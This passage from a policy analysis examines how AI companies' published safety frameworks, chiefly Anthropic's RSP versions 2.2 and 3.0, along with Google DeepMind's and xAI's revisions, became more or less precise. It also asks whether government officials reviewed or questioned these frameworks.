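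Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for GovAI, points out that from the second version of the policy onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protection. Many people thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. An official who read the policy closely after October 2024 could have told the public about the footnote.

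Anthropic (2026) justified the rewrite partly by arguing that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This is good evidence for the vagueness explanation, because if Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold, an official with only the published text had little chance of doing so.

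Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with a public list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, which can be quite precise. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of finding, by January 2027, at least as many serious ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. This goal is much easier to check than a promise of adequate safeguards, but Anthropic would not have broken a commitment by missing it.

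Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably, partly because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". They published this assessment by 17 March, three weeks after the new policy came out, so a major revision didn't prevent a prompt review.

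It is not known whether any government commented on the loss of the pledge. Kanishka Narayan did not mention it that April when he answered the British MP's question about independent safety assessments.

Anthropic makes its changes fairly easy to follow by giving reasons for them and publishing a marked-up comparison with most new versions. Other companies have explained less. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream to look for new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such workstream in version 2. When Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the SaferAI study, the researchers rescored the affected criteria but found no clear justification for several of the weaker commitments. Officials could also have reassessed the revised frameworks, or asked the companies why they had made the changes.

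### Whether a vague text can be reviewed

Vagueness doesn't rule out every kind of review. Outsiders have graded these documents since 2023, when a team scored six companies' policies in four days. Vagueness hardly affects a coverage check, because an official can still see that a company hasn't said when it will test its models. In an adequacy review, it rules out a favourable verdict, but the official can still report that the company hasn't shown that its measures are enough.

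Vague wording hinders compliance checks most, because an official has to decide what an ambiguous commitment means before deciding whether the company has broken it. This problem arose in the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI.

If a company says that the details missing from its framework are in an internal document, an official can ask to see it, since the Seoul commitments allowed companies to share such details in confidence. This responds to an objection that defenders of the explanation might make, that "too vague to judge" is hardly worth publishing because the company can point to such a document.

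Parts of the frameworks are quite specific, which is a bigger problem for the explanation. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. G42 listed the four executives on its governance board and promised an external audit every year. If vagueness kept officials quiet, one would expect them to have commented on passages like these, but there is no known public assessment of either.

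In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark also praised an area in which the text was tentative, welcoming the priority Google had given to deception by AI models, which is one way a model can be misaligned. In the next version of its framework, that September, Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

### Whether official silence made the texts vague

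The lack of government evaluation may also have contributed to the vagueness, since no official reader asked companies to be precise. A specific promise can embarrass a company that breaks it, and companies have little reason to take that risk if governments welcome vague promises equally.

If so, the frameworks should have become clearer once laws gave officials a reason to read them. Anthropic's policy is a convenient test. Version 2.2 dates from May 2025, before the EU duties began in August 2025 and the California duties in January 2026, and version 3.0 came after both. The table draws on Williams and Freund and on Anthropic's own texts.

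| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unready safeguards | Implied pause, with an exception if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards | Delay only under narrow conditions | Looser |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels ahead, partly undefined | Set out for the next level only | Less detailed |
| Protection of model weights from foreign states | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry | Looser |
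| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report on all public models | Risk Report every three to six months | More precise |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards | Public goals, many with dates, but not binding | More precise, less binding |

Anthropic became more precise about what it would report, but its commitments to act became less firm. The laws may have contributed to the more precise reporting. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports seem broadly consistent with the information that companies must provide under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. But Anthropic doesn't attribute either change to the laws, and it says that its list of goals gives the public much more detail than existing legislation requires.

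The company also uses separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025, to address legal duties that go beyond its policy. A demanding official might therefore have had more effect on that framework than on the better-known policy. Stelling and colleagues saw both documents and graded version 2.2 of the policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

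Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer after the EU duties began. Version 2.0 had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI progress from its 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced those dates with "historical rates" and dropped the 2x figure. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In August, xAI had changed several promises in its framework from "would" to "may" and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

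California's law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework but not for writing it loosely. A cautious lawyer would prefer "appropriate governance function" to the names of three councils, since the company could be breaking its framework if one of them failed to meet. This incentive can't fully explain the revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI, which came months before the law took effect.

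These cases show that a legal duty to write a framework doesn't by itself make the public text clearer. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if an official read the text and objected to it. The AI Office could not enforce the EU rules until August 2026, and no official is known to have publicly asked a company to clarify a particular clause.

There is a small sign that objections can lead companies to clarify their frameworks. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came out, readers pointed out that doubling the rate of AI progress could mean doubling either the growth in AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified within six weeks that it meant the first. The AI Office, unlike those readers, has power over AI companies, and it could ask Google DeepMind why it removed the figure from its threshold. If Google DeepMind then restored the figure, that would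 be good evidence that questions from officials can make a framework more precise.
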